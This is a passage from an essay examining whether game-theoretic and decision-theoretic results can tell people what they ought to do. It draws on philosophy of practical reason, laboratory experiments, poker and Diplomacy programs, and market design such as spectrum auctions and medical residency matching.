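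This result is narrower than it may sound. Pigden points out that it does not support the view that value claims are neither true nor false. Russell proves parallel barriers between the past and the future and between particular and universal statements, and nobody concludes from these that statements about the future lack a truth value. The theorem also allows a necessary connection between the facts about Ann and what she ought to do, since the principle that connects them would not be a truth of logic. Work on the formal details continues. *A Relevant Framework for Barriers to Entailment* (2025), for example, relates Hume's law to a rule in relevance logic, a family of logics that require the premises of an argument to bear on its conclusion. But an adviser who has only facts still has to add a premise, and the difficulty is finding one that is true.

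### Kant's hypothetical imperative

Kant called advice of this kind a hypothetical imperative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example "if you intend to go to law school, take the LSAT", the American entrance test. The command no longer applies if the student drops her plan. A categorical imperative, such as the command to help someone drowning nearby, applies whatever a person's aims are. By "wanting" an end, Kant meant something closer to intending it. People can want an expensive car and sensibly refuse the job that would pay for it, so the adviser needs the premise that Ann *intends* to get venison.

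Kant thought that hypothetical imperatives needed "no special discussion", because anyone who wills an end also wills the necessary means, so far as reason governs what they do. People sometimes fail to will the means, so willing them can't simply be part of what "willing an end" means. The philosopher John Broome imagines a man who knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the window. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing until the fire kills him. Something has gone wrong with him, although he has no false beliefs.

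He is also a problem for Hume, who thought that whenever people call an action unreasonable, the fault really lies in a false belief. Several philosophers conclude that Hume had no theory of practical reason at all. If they are right, economists who call their theory Humean cannot even get the rule "choose the means to your ends" from him.

In *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished two sentences that sound alike. "If the hut is not heated, it will not become habitable" states a necessary condition. "If you want to make the hut habitable, you ought to heat it" is what he called a technical norm. It directs someone who has that aim, and it presupposes that the first sentence is true. Game theorists can prove sentences of the first kind. If the "ought" means only that heating is necessary, as when a mechanic says that an engine must have oil, the technical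 norm is harmless but adds nothing to the statement of the necessary condition.

A rule can apply to a person without giving her a reason to follow it. Philippa Foot pointed this out in 1972 using rules of etiquette and club rules, which apply to people whether or not following them serves their ends. She was writing about morality, but the point also applies to rules of rational choice. A theorist who shows that Ann has broken such a rule still has to explain why this should matter to her.

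### Aims that nobody should have

Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes he must kill his rival to do so. On the *narrow reading*, the missing premise is that anyone who intends an end, and believes some means necessary for it, ought to intend those means. It follows that the ruler ought to intend to kill his rival. Philosophers call this problem the bootstrapping objection, because the ruler would have created an obligation to murder just by adopting a bad aim.

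In *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, Rippon objects that if the principle were limited to ends that people ought to have, it couldn't explain what is rational about clever reasoning towards a bad end. A poisoner who picks the right dose reasons better than one who picks the wrong dose, though neither should poison anyone.

Broome and others therefore prefer the *wide reading*. The ruler ought to do one of three things: intend to kill his rival, give up his intention to stay in power, or give up his belief that the killing is necessary. He can comply by retiring, so it doesn't follow that he ought to kill anyone. Similarly, Ann can hunt stag or stop intending to have venison. An adviser who accepts the wide reading can tell her that her attitudes don't fit together, but to tell her to hunt stag, he must also show that she should keep her aim.

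The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* sets out objections to the wide reading. If the ruler cannot change his aim or his belief, killing is the only way left to comply. If people also ought to do whatever is necessary for doing what they ought, a plausible principle, then he ought to intend the murder after all. Michael Bratman replies that the reason to be coherent comes from a reason to govern oneself, and disappears when a person can no longer revise his ends. Another objection is that the wide reading treats all three ways of restoring coherence as equally good, yet it would be odd for Ann to do so by persuading herself, without evidence, that venison grows on trees.

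It is also unclear what reason anyone has to be coherent, and Niko Kolodny argues that there may be none. On his view, someone who tells the man on the windowsill that rationality requires him to move is pointing out what he already believes he has reason to do, and that belief could be false. Christine Korsgaard gives the requirement more authority. She thinks that willing an end means committing oneself to realising it, so a person who neglects the means breaks a law she has given herself. In her view, someone who always let herself be diverted from her ends would not be an agent at all.

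Critics of Korsgaard reply that people sometimes pursue ends they see nothing good in, and that an occasional lapse doesn't threaten anyone's agency. Kolodny's view has trouble with a man who knows he should give up his plan to kill his boss but takes the next step in it. He seems to get something right about means and ends, even though he ignores his own judgement. The dispute is unresolved, and an adviser cannot safely rely on either view. Showing that Ann would be incoherent if she kept her aim and stayed at home is not enough to show that she ought to hunt.

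Even if Ann ought to achieve an end, it may not follow that she ought to take a necessary step towards it. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made this point in 1986 with the example of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission. If he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review. Many people think he should decline, although Benjamin Kiesewetter objects that, if so, he could not do everything he ought to do. Ann is in a similar position if Ben is likely to chase hares. She has to hunt stag to get venison, but if she does, she will probably get nothing. In both cases the advice should take account of the chance of success, which depends on Procrastinate's own later conduct in the first case and on Ben's in the second.

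### What the expected-utility theorem shows

The usual way to take account of chances is to maximise expected utility. The payoffs in a game are normally utilities, and von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 when such numbers exist. Suppose Ann ranks every gamble over a share of a stag, a hare and nothing, and that her preferences meet four conditions:

- They are complete, so she can compare any two gambles.
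- They are transitive, so if she prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, she prefers *x* to *z*.
- They are continuous, so some gamble between a better and a worse outcome is exactly as good to her as one in the middle.
- They are independent, so mixing the same third gamble into two others in equal measure never reverses her preference between them.

By the theorem, a theorist can then give each outcome a number such that Ann always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number.

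To find the numbers, he can assign 0 to nothing and 2 to a share of a stag. He then asks what chance of the stag, with nothing otherwise, she finds as good as a hare for sure. If she answers one half, a hare is worth 1 to her. If she answers three quarters, it is worth 1.5, and doubling her numbers gives the payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 for the hunter Skyrms describes. Buchak explains in *Decision Theory* that Leonard Savage extended the method in 1954 so that a person's preferences between acts also yield her probabilities.

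Such a representation theorem is a conditional, and it contains no "ought". Buchak notes that "maximise expected utility" also has a narrow and a wide reading. On the narrow reading, Ann should maximise the expectation of the utilities she has. On the wide reading, she should have preferences that *some* utility function would fit. Only the wide reading is equivalent to the four conditions, and if her preferences violate them, she can comply by changing whichever preferences she likes.

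Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, show how little these conditions require. Jones wants nothing more than to drink the glass of fine whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. He may still meet the conditions, because his behaviour may fit the utilities of some imaginary puritan. A theorist can conclude that Jones should have drunk the whisky only by assuming that the utilities and probabilities that fit his preferences are also his actual desires and degrees of belief.

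Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption fails whether it is a claim about psychology or a definition. The psychological claim lacks support, and people often don't seem to maximise anything. Many will cross town to save 10 dollars on a 50-dollar grocery bill, but not to save 10 dollars on a 2,295-dollar computer. If the assumption is true by definition, as it is for those who treat payoffs as records of choice, everyone who has utilities already maximises them and has no use for the advice.

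The argument may also be invalid. Its premises are that people whose preferences meet the conditions maximise expected utility, and that preferences ought to meet the conditions. It concludes that people ought to maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg compare this to the case of a driver who goes faster when he wears a seat belt. He ought to wear it, but it doesn't follow that he ought to drive faster.

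Someone could give up the theorem as a foundation and define rational preferences as those that meet the conditions. Małecka (2019) argues in *The normative decision theory in economics* that the conditions then explain what "rational" means, and that explaining a word does not prescribe behaviour. The definition is also too broad, since a hunter who reliably chose the smallest chance of eating would satisfy all four conditions. As Hammond observes in *Rationality in Economics*, consistency cannot be all there is to rationality, because nobody should minimise what it is rational to maximise.

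### Paying for inconsistency

The money-pump argument, which Hammond traces to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, is meant to give people a reason to be consistent. Suppose Ann prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a coin to swap any drink for one she prefers. She starts with tea. She pays one coin to swap it for cocoa, another to swap the cocoa for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. She now has the drink she started with and three fewer coins, and the trader can repeat the same swaps.

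The most common reply is that Ann can see what the trader is doing and refuse to deal with him. Hammond adds that the pump works only if she keeps paying at least some minimum amount for each swap, and she may become less willing to pay as her money runs out. He also argues that her preferences between pairs of drinks don't determine what she should choose when all three are available. He concludes that the argument does not show that people should remove every intransitivity from their preferences.

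Even a money pump that works shows only that Ann loses money, which counts against her preferences if she has reason to keep it. Defenders of the argument therefore often treat the loss as a symptom of inconsistency. In the version Buchak describes, Ann accepts each of three trades but would reject them as a package, so she values the same thing differently under two descriptions. This argument is better because her preferences would be inconsistent even if she never met a trader. But it again raises the question of what reason she has to be coherent. Hume's view doesn't supply one, since he thought that pure desires cannot contradict each other. Sugden infers that a Humean could call Ann's preferences irrational only if they rested on inconsistent beliefs, and he argues that the standard conditions on rational preference are far stronger than Hume's view can justify.

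Hammond prefers to start from choices made in sequence. A teenager would most like to smoke for a few years and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and would least like to smoke for life. Once addicted, however, she will want to continue. If she ignores this, she smokes for life, and if she foresees it, she never starts. If she could settle the matter in a single choice, she would smoke for a few years and stop. The result therefore depends on how the decision is divided into steps. Hammond's principle of consequentialism excludes this by requiring that what a person ends up with depend only on which consequences were available. Buchak reports that in 1988 Hammond derived the main conditions of expected-utility theory from this principle and some further assumptions about sequential choice.

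Many people will find the principle attractive, but it is still a claim about how people should choose. Someone who thinks it matters whether she broke a promise to reach an outcome can reject the principle, unless the theorist counts the broken promise as one of the consequences.

### The premises behind an equilibrium recommendation

Games need more premises than solitary choices do. Suppose Ann and Ben own the only two cafés on a square, and each can charge a high or a low price. High prices are best for them jointly, but each gains by undercutting the other, so a single day's trade is a prisoner's dilemma. They expect to go on competing, so an adviser tells Ann to play her part in the equilibrium where both use Skyrms's "trigger" strategy, which here means charging the high price until the other cuts it. He relies on four premises that no theorem contains:

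1. The aim is worth having. Ann has a good reason to seek profit, and doesn't merely happen to want it.
2. The payoffs capture the aim. If she also wants pensioners to be able to afford her coffee, a table of takings leaves out part of what she is after.
3. Her beliefs are justified. Trigger is the better choice only if Ben is likely enough to play it too, and she needs evidence that he is.
4. No moral limit excludes the act. The customers pay for the high prices, and they are not players in the game.

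He also needs a principle to connect them, for instance that people ought to choose the permissible act that best serves a worthwhile aim, given justified beliefs. Some philosophers dispute even this, because they think people need only do well enough.

Someone choosing alone also needs premises about aims, payoffs and moral limits. The difficulty special to games is that Ann needs evidence about another person who is trying to predict her. If she had a dominant strategy, she could do without most of that evidence, but she would still need the other three premises. In the café case, the premise about moral limits is the weakest. Competition law in most countries would forbid Ann and Ben to agree on their prices, however stable the equilibrium and however well they knew each other.

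Solomon (1999) writes in *Game Theory As A Model For Business And Business Ethics* that someone who actually practised the "rationality" of game theory "would be something of a monster". The usual answer, that payoffs may include concern for others, doesn't help an adviser whose client doesn't care about others. Solomon's moral objection applies to the adviser if he infers what that client ought to do directly from her payoffs.

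### Whether evolution can justify equilibrium

Some theorists have hoped to justify equilibrium without relying on anyone's reasoning. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price argued in 1973 that natural selection favours stable strategies. A strategy is stable in this sense if no rare alternative can spread once nearly every animal in a population uses it. Every such strategy is a best response to itself and so forms a Nash equilibrium. The same idea works for customs if people copy whoever is doing well, much as in the "mass-action" interpretation in Nash's thesis. Players need no common knowledge, because strategies that do badly disappear.

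The fact that a strategy survives does not show that people ought to play it. Critics object that this inference derives an "ought" from an "is", and the prisoner's dilemma shows that they are right. In a population whose members meet at random to play it, defectors always earn more than cooperators, so defection takes over, even though everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated.

Survival may also have little to do with what a player wants. Hammond remarks that biologists can treat a gene's survival as a measurable objective even though the organism carrying the gene knows nothing about it. Someone who wants a quiet life and no children has no reason to adopt a strategy just because it left her ancestors with many descendants.

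Evolution can still support the premise about beliefs. In the stag hunt, stag hunters do better than hare hunters only if there are enough of them, so a village may settle on either custom, depending on how many villagers hunted stag at first. If Ann's village has hunted stag for generations, she has good reason to expect a stranger from the village to hunt stag too. She could not get that evidence from the payoff table. That expectation justifies hunting stag only if she also has reason to want what the stag hunters get.

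In some games even this evidence doesn't determine what Ann should choose. In Risse's game, where each player pushes or yields, a population settles into the symmetric equilibrium. Ann then knows the odds she faces, but pushing and yielding have the same expected payoff for her.

### Gauthier's morals from rational choice

If rational choice itself produced moral limits, an adviser would not need to look outside the theory for them. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that it does. He compares a *straightforward maximiser*, who always takes the act with the highest expected payoff, with a *constrained maximiser*, who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if she expects the other player to cooperate and otherwise defects. He assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can tell which kind they are more often than they would by chance, but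 not always.

Suppose half the population is constrained, the other half is straightforward, and the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Two constrained players recognise each other with probability 0.8 and get 2 each; otherwise both defect and get 1. A straightforward player fools a constrained one with probability 0.2, in which case the straightforward player gets 3 and the constrained player gets 0; otherwise both get 1. A constrained player then expects 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.3 from each meeting. A straightforward player gets 1 from another straightforward player and expects 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 from a constrained one, which averages 1.2. Constrained players therefore do better. But if the probability of being fooled rises to 0.3, straightforward players expect 1.3 and constrained players only 1.25, so the result depends on how well people can read each other.

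Gauthier adds rules for what constrained people should agree to. They must divide the gains so that the largest relative concession anyone makes is as small as possible, and nobody may start the bargaining from a position gained by making others worse off. He concludes that a person with no moral feelings would have reason to become someone who keeps fair agreements.

The best-known objection is that a good reason to have a disposition need not be a good reason to act on it. Derek Parfit gave an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but that does not make his ravings afterwards rational. By the same reasoning, Ann may do better by becoming a constrained maximiser, but once Ben has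 cooperated, she gets 3 if she defects and 2 if she cooperates.

Gauthier answered that if a disposition is the most rational one to have, the acts that express it are rational too. Parfit's example makes this hard to accept without qualification. A defender can still ask why rationality should apply to single acts and not to dispositions or plans, but that is a disagreement over how to define "rational", which comparing payoffs will not settle.

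Gauthier's argument also applies only to people who can benefit each other, and he accepted that those with nothing to offer fall outside a morality of this kind. If a hunter cares nothing for her hungry children, and they can never do anything for her, his argument leaves her free to gamble with their food.

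## Whether following game-theoretic advice pays

Records of how people play can help settle only whether players who follow a piece of advice get more of what they want, not whether their aims are worth having or whether it is acceptable for a hunter to gamble with her children's food. In most laboratory experiments the aim is money, because the experimenters pay subjects according to their results. A subject who also cares about fairness may earn less and still be content, so low earnings alone do not prove a mistake.

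### One equilibrium, two penalties

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) tested games that subjects played only once. For each game, they found payoffs that led subjects to play close to equilibrium, then changed the payoffs so that subjects played far from it. One of the games was the traveller's dilemma, which Rubinstein tried on visitors to his website for imaginary money. Goeree and Holt had 50 subjects play it for real money, with claims between 180 and 300 cents. As before, both players received the lower claim, and the player who claimed more paid the other a penalty, which was 180 cents in one version and 5 cents in the other.

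The only equilibrium in both versions is for both players to claim 180. With the large penalty, nearly 80 per cent of subjects claimed 180 or close to it. With the small penalty, about as many claimed the maximum, and the average claim was 280. To see what the equilibrium advice was worth, suppose Ann is choosing between 180 and 299, and the other player claims either 180 or 300.

| Penalty | Ann claims | She gets, if the other claims 180 | She gets, if the other claims 300 |
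| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 | 180 | 180 | 360 |
| 180 | 299 | 0 | 479 |
| 5 | 180 | 180 | 185 |
| 5 | 299 | 175 | 304 |

With the large penalty, 180 is the better claim if more than about 40 per cent of the other players choose it. With the small penalty, it is better only if more than about 96 per cent do. An adviser who looks only at the equilibrium recommends 180 in both cases, but against these subjects that advice is right only when the penalty is large.

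Practice doesn't always help him. In another experiment, students made claims between 80 and 200 over ten rounds, with randomly chosen partners. When the penalty was 50, the average claim came close to the equilibrium of 80. When it was 10, the average began at about 180 and was 186 in the last five rounds, so players moved further from equilibrium with experience.

### Guessing below the average

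In 1995 Rosemarie Nagel published an experiment in which groups of 15 to 18 people each named a number from 0 to 100. The prize went to whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average. The target can't be above 67, so nobody should name a higher number. If nobody does, the target can't be above 45, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero, the only equilibrium. No one named zero in the first round, and anyone who had would have lost, because the average was about 37, which put the target near 24.

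Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior*, reduced the group to two players. Two thirds of the average of two numbers is below their midpoint, so the lower number is closer to the target. If Ann says 20 and Ben says 50, the average is 35 and the target is about 23, so Ann wins. A player who names zero therefore wins or ties whatever the other does, and she no longer has to consider whether the other understands the game. Yet only 13 of 132 students named zero in the first round, and 28 chose numbers above 50. Economists at conferences also chose numbers well above zero.

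A clever player who doubts the others may have good reason to choose a high number in a large group, but not in the two-person game. Grosskopf and Nagel cite an analysis of comments from newspaper readers who had entered a large contest of this kind. Almost half of the commenters identified zero as the equilibrium, but 80 per cent of those chose a different number because they expected others to miss the equilibrium.

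The students played ten rounds with the same partner. Telling them to choose zero would have helped nearly all of them in the first round. By the last round, 25 of the 34 who saw their partner's number each time chose zero, compared with 12 of the 46 who learned only whether they had won and 13 of the 52 who learned nothing. Most of those with full information then sensibly raised their numbers when they moved to a large group. But subjects who played in the large group first also raised theirs when they moved to the two-person game, which made no sense. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that subjects mostly adapt to what they see instead of looking for a dominant strategy.

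### The price of stopping at once

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), McKelvey and Palfrey paid people to play a game like the short centipede, in which, according to backward induction, Ann should stop immediately. On each turn, a player either takes the larger of two pots of money or passes, which doubles both pots. The dollar amounts below come from *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an account in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*.

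| Turn | Who chooses | Ann gets, if the chooser takes | Ben gets, if the chooser takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ann | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Ben | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Ann | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Ben | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody takes | | 6.40 | 1.60 |

EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, reports that the first player took the money at once in only 7 per cent of these games. The figure was 1 per cent in a six-move version and 15 per cent in a version with higher stakes. Of the 138 subjects, one took the money at every opportunity and nine never did.

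If Ann follows the equilibrium advice, she gets $0.40 each game. If she instead passes once and plans to take the money at turn 3, she gets $1.60 when Ben passes and $0.20 when he takes. Passing earns her more on average if Ben passes more than one time in seven. In the experiment, players in Ben's position passed about 62 per cent of the time, so Ann could have expected 0.62 × $1.60 + 0.38 × $0.20, or about $1.07 a game. Over ten games, that comes to nearly $11, compared with $4 from following the equilibrium advice.

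Engineering & Science adds the 3-dollar show-up fee and contrasts the resulting 7 dollars with the 75 that one subject took home. The comparison is unfair, because even ten perfect games at these stakes would have earned only 67 dollars, including the fee. That subject must have played a longer game or one with higher stakes.

McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that players pass because they think the other may be an altruist who likes to see both pots grow. A selfish player then has a reason to pass at first and take the money later. *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* tested a version in which the total never changes. The pots start equal, and each pass moves a quarter of one pot into the other. Taking at once is both the equilibrium and the fair division, so altruism gives nobody a reason to pass. More than half of the games still went beyond the first move, though all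 ended early.

The advice to stop at once is safer here. Ann gets half the money if she takes it immediately. If she passes, she gets 37.5 per cent if Ben then takes and can get about 72 per cent if he passes too, so passing pays only if Ben passes more than 36 per cent of the time. McKelvey, Palfrey and Mark Fey eventually explained both experiments with a model in which all players make mistakes, make costly ones less often, and know that others make them too. A player who expects the other to make mistakes may therefore reasonably pass.

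### What a forecast is worth

Schelling wrote in 1960 that a normative theory should produce strategies at least as good as those people find without it. The economists Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong devised a way to measure this. They find the best response to a theory's forecast of the other players' choices, then calculate what that response would have earned against the choices subjects actually made. The theory's *economic value* is this amount minus what the average subject earned.

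They compared equilibrium with a model of limited reasoning, in which a player who takes no steps of reasoning chooses at random. A player who takes one step gives the best response to random choice. A player who takes two steps gives the best response to a mixture of those two kinds of player, and so on. In most experiments, players average about one and a half steps. To avoid giving the model an unfair advantage, they estimated this average from four sets of experiments and used it to forecast the fifth. The figures are in experimental payoffs.

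| Games | Average subject earned | Added by equilibrium forecast | Added by limited-reasoning forecast | Added by knowing the actual choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix games, first set | 195 | 5 | 13 | 48 |
| Matrix games, second set | 586 | 30 | 55 | 78 |
| Matrix games, third set | 264 | 15 | 22 | 42 |
| Games with mixed equilibria | 328 | −17 | 132 | 380 |
| Market entry | 118 | 2 | 10 | 58 |

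In four of the five sets, someone who trusted the equilibrium forecast would have done better than the average subject, which counts against dismissing equilibrium advice altogether. But the rival forecast did better in all five, and even it usually missed about half or more of what a player could have gained by knowing the actual choices. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey, likewise argues that nonequilibrium models can often improve on equilibrium when people play a game for the first time.

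In one game from the third set, subjects could do better by acting on the equilibrium forecast. One player had a dominant strategy, and 92 per cent of subjects in that position used it. The other player only had to expect this and reply to it, but 36 per cent of subjects in that position did not. Those who replied correctly could expect about 66 points, compared with about 36 for the rest. The equilibrium advice worked here because it relied on a single, very plausible assumption about the opponent.

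The economic value of a theory is how much its advice would raise one player's earnings if her opponents kept playing as before. If everyone acted on the limited-reasoning forecast, they would all think one step further and the forecast would be wrong. An equilibrium forecast would become correct if everyone acted on it, but it would then have no economic value, because the average player would already be earning as much as she could by following it.

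### Games in which equilibrium gives a guarantee

In two-person zero-sum games, Ann doesn't need to forecast what Ben will do if she is content with a guaranteed minimum. Ken Binmore and two colleagues tested the following game in the laboratory. The numbers are what Ann wins from Ben.

| | Ben: left | Ben: centre | Ben: right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Ann: top** | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| **Ann: middle** | 2 | 0 | −1 |
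| **Ann: bottom** | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In equilibrium, Ann plays bottom two thirds of the time and each of the other rows one sixth. She then loses an average of 0.33 a round whichever column Ben chooses, and no strategy guarantees her a smaller loss. Subjects in Ben's position played right 83 per cent of the time, left 13 per cent and centre 4 per cent. Those in Ann's position chose the three rows about equally often, playing bottom less than in equilibrium, perhaps because it can never win anything. Against these opponents, they could expect to lose about 0.5 a round. The equilibrium mixture would have reduced that to 0.33. Someone who had predicted that Ben would usually play right could have played bottom every time and lost only 0.17.

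The mixture did better than the average player but worse than a good forecaster. The negative figure for games with mixed equilibria is consistent with this, because Camerer, Ho and Chong tested best responses to the equilibrium forecast. Against Ben's equilibrium mixture all three rows do equally well, as heads and tails did in matching pennies, so any of them is a best response, but Ann is protected only if she plays the mixture itself.

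Professional athletes come much closer to equilibrium. In a 2003 paper, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta analysed 1,417 penalty kicks in professional football. Kickers scored 58 per cent of the time when both players chose left and 70 per cent when both chose right. They scored 95 per cent of the time when the kicker chose left and the goalkeeper right, and 93 per cent when the kicker chose right and the goalkeeper left.

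If the kicker chooses the left with probability *g*, the goalkeeper can't gain by favouring either side when 58*g* + 93(1 − *g*) = 95*g* + 70(1 − *g*), which gives a *g* of about 0.38. Unrounded scoring rates give 0.39, and the kickers chose the left 40 per cent of the time. The same calculation for goalkeepers gives 42 per cent, which matches how often they chose the left. The players' choices also showed no pattern from one kick to the next.

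Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that servers in major tennis matches won about equally often when serving to either side, as equilibrium requires, but switched sides more often than they would have by chance. An opponent who noticed could have exploited this. In these studies, researchers observed what experts do and did not assign some of the players to receive equilibrium advice. The results suggest that experience can teach equilibrium play when opponents watch each other closely. For a penalty kicker who already plays this way, a game theorist's advice would mainly be a warning not to become predictable.

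A stronger test came in January 2017, when Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It won about $1.8 million in chips in 120,000 hands. The game is far too large to solve exactly, so the program first computed an approximate equilibrium for a simplified version by playing against itself. During each hand, it computed a more detailed strategy for the current situation. Overnight, it computed better replies to bet sizes that the professionals had used but that were missing from the simplified version.

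Libratus did not try to find out which opponents bluffed too much. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player only breaks even against bad opponents, but in poker many mistakes lose money even against someone who isn't looking for them. The two players also alternate positions, so an exact equilibrium player won't lose on average over time. In this kind of game, therefore, a program that followed the advice to approximate equilibrium and ignore the opponent's psychology beat some of the best human players.

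With three or more players, the guarantee disappears, because each player may follow a different equilibrium, as the two hunters could. Pluribus, a later program by Brown and Sandholm, nevertheless beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Game-theoretic advice can therefore work without a guarantee. It may have worked here because poker players have few chances to cooperate.

### Learning to play with strangers

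In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe and can hardly advance without each other's help. Researchers at Facebook AI Research tested whether a program could learn to play it well through self-play alone, without records of human games. Their program, DORA, reached a superhuman standard in a two-player version, which is zero-sum, but did poorly in the seven-player game when it played with programs trained on human games. The researchers took this as a sign that Diplomacy has several equilibria, and that self-play can lead to one that other players do not share.

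This is the hunters' problem on a larger scale. An agent that has met only copies of itself may respond perfectly to their customs but misread an offer of support from a stranger with different ones, and more computing power won't help it work out what those customs are.

In 2022 the same laboratory trained an agent called Diplodocus through self-play while keeping its play fairly close to that of humans. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of it scored higher on average than anyone else who played more than two games. Cicero, a related program that could also negotiate in writing, scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games that year. Both used game-theoretic methods to choose good moves but based their expectations of other players on records of human play, which is close to what Kadane and Larkey had recommended to a single player.

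Language models have made some of the same mistakes. In an experiment that Elif Akata and colleagues published in 2025, GPT-4 did well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where acting in its own interest was usually enough. It did worse in a game where the two players preferred different meeting places. When its partner alternated between the two places, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, although taking turns would have been fair to both. It coordinated better when the researchers made it predict its partner's choice before making its own.

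Iuliia Alekseenko and colleagues, also in 2025, gave several models Nagel's guessing game. Most chose lower numbers than people do and adjusted them to the opponents described, but none found the dominant strategy in the two-person version. Someone who asked one of these models for advice would have had help predicting what others would choose, but would not have learned that the two-person game has a best choice whatever the opponent does. These were early models, so the results are weak evidence about later ones.

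### Changing the game for the players

A theorist can advise the auctioneer on which rules to use instead of advising Ann on how to bid. In the sealed-bid auction for a painting worth 100 to her, Ann's best bid depended on what Ben would do. If the highest bidder still wins but pays only the second-highest bid, Ann should bid 100 whether Ben is rational, foolish or spiteful. If he bids less than 100, she wins and pays his bid, and bidding lower could only make her lose a painting she would have bought at a profit. If he bids more, she could win only by paying more than the painting is worth to her.

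William Vickrey described the second-price auction in 1961. It solves the bidder's problem but not necessarily the seller's. New Zealand used it to sell radio and television licences in 1990, and in one sale the winner bid 100,000 New Zealand dollars but paid the next-highest bid, which was 6 dollars. The winner had no reason to regret following the theory, but the government was publicly embarrassed and had reason to ask whether it had wanted an efficient allocation or money.

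In 1993 Congress passed a law telling the US Federal Communications Commission to auction radio spectrum. The law's goals included efficient use, quick deployment, a return for the public and avoiding an excessive concentration of licences. Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee proposed selling many licences at once over repeated rounds. A telephone company might want two neighbouring regions or neither, and this format let it see how prices were developing before committing itself. Bidders who held back to see what others did would lose the right to bid later. The first auction, in July 1994, raised 617 million dollars from ten licences.

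Nobody could calculate the equilibrium of such a complicated auction. Theory helped identify dangers, such as bidders waiting to bid, and laboratory trials helped test the rules. Rubinstein's doubt about how much credit game theory deserves is therefore reasonable. The revenue doesn't resolve it, because nobody sold the same licences under other rules. The bidders still had to predict what the others would do. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* mentions this auction as a case in which people's first responses to a game matter in themselves, because the bidders had no earlier round of the same market to learn from.

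In *The Economist as Engineer* (2002), Alvin Roth compared designing markets to building bridges. The physics of a bridge may be simple, but an engineer also has to know about soil, wind and metal fatigue. Roth's main example was the market for newly qualified American doctors.

### Why applicants should tell the truth

In the 1940s, American hospitals competed for medical students by making offers up to two years before graduation. In the early 1950s the profession set up a clearing house, to which students and hospitals submit rankings of each other. The procedure now in use is based on *deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962. Each applicant applies to her first choice. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and a hospital may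 drop an applicant it has kept if one it ranks higher applies. When no rejected applicant has a hospital left to try, the provisional places become final.

The result is *stable*, which means no applicant and hospital would both rather have each other than what they got. If Ann prefers a hospital to the one she got, she must have applied there, and it must have filled its places with people it ranks above her.

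Ann might still think she can improve her chances by moving an ambitious choice down her list. Suppose there are three hospitals with one place each.

| Applicant | Her or his ranking | Hospital | Its ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | City, Lake, Hill | City | Carol, Ann, Bob |
| Bob | City, Lake, Hill | Lake | Bob, Ann, Carol |
| Carol | Lake, City, Hill | Hill | Ann, Bob, Carol |

If everyone is truthful, Ann and Bob apply to City, which keeps Ann. Bob then applies to Lake and displaces Carol, who applies to City and displaces Ann. Lake prefers Bob to Ann, so she ends up at Hill. She would end up there even if she put Lake first, although her application to City seems to have caused the trouble by sending Bob to Lake. Lake would keep her at first and reject Carol, Carol would apply to City and displace Bob, and Bob would apply to Lake and displace Ann. City would then reject her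 too.

A general proof uses two known facts about deferred acceptance. The first is that when applicants propose, each gets the best place she could get in any stable result. The second is that the same applicants get places in every stable result.

1. Suppose that a false list gets Ann into hospital *H*, which she prefers to what the truth would get her. The result would still be stable if she had listed only *H*.
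2. It follows from the second fact that, if she lists only *H*, every stable result gives her a place.
3. Now suppose that she submits her true list but cuts it off after *H*. If this got her a place, the result would also be stable for her full list, and by the first fact the truth would have got her a place at least as good as *H*. So the shortened list gets her nothing.
4. The result in which she gets nothing is also stable if she lists only *H*, because shortening her list creates no new objection. This contradicts step 2, so the false list can't have helped her.

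The proof holds whatever lists others submit, but only for the side that proposes. Roth proved in 1982 that no procedure that always gives stable results makes truthfulness dominant for everyone. In the mid-1990s, student groups complained that the clearing house favoured hospitals, which had been the proposing side. Its board commissioned Roth to redesign it, and he and Elliott Peranson put the applicants on the proposing side. They estimated that the change would affect only about one applicant in a thousand. When couples want jobs near each other, a stable result may not exist, but computations on past data suggested that the procedure would almost always find one.

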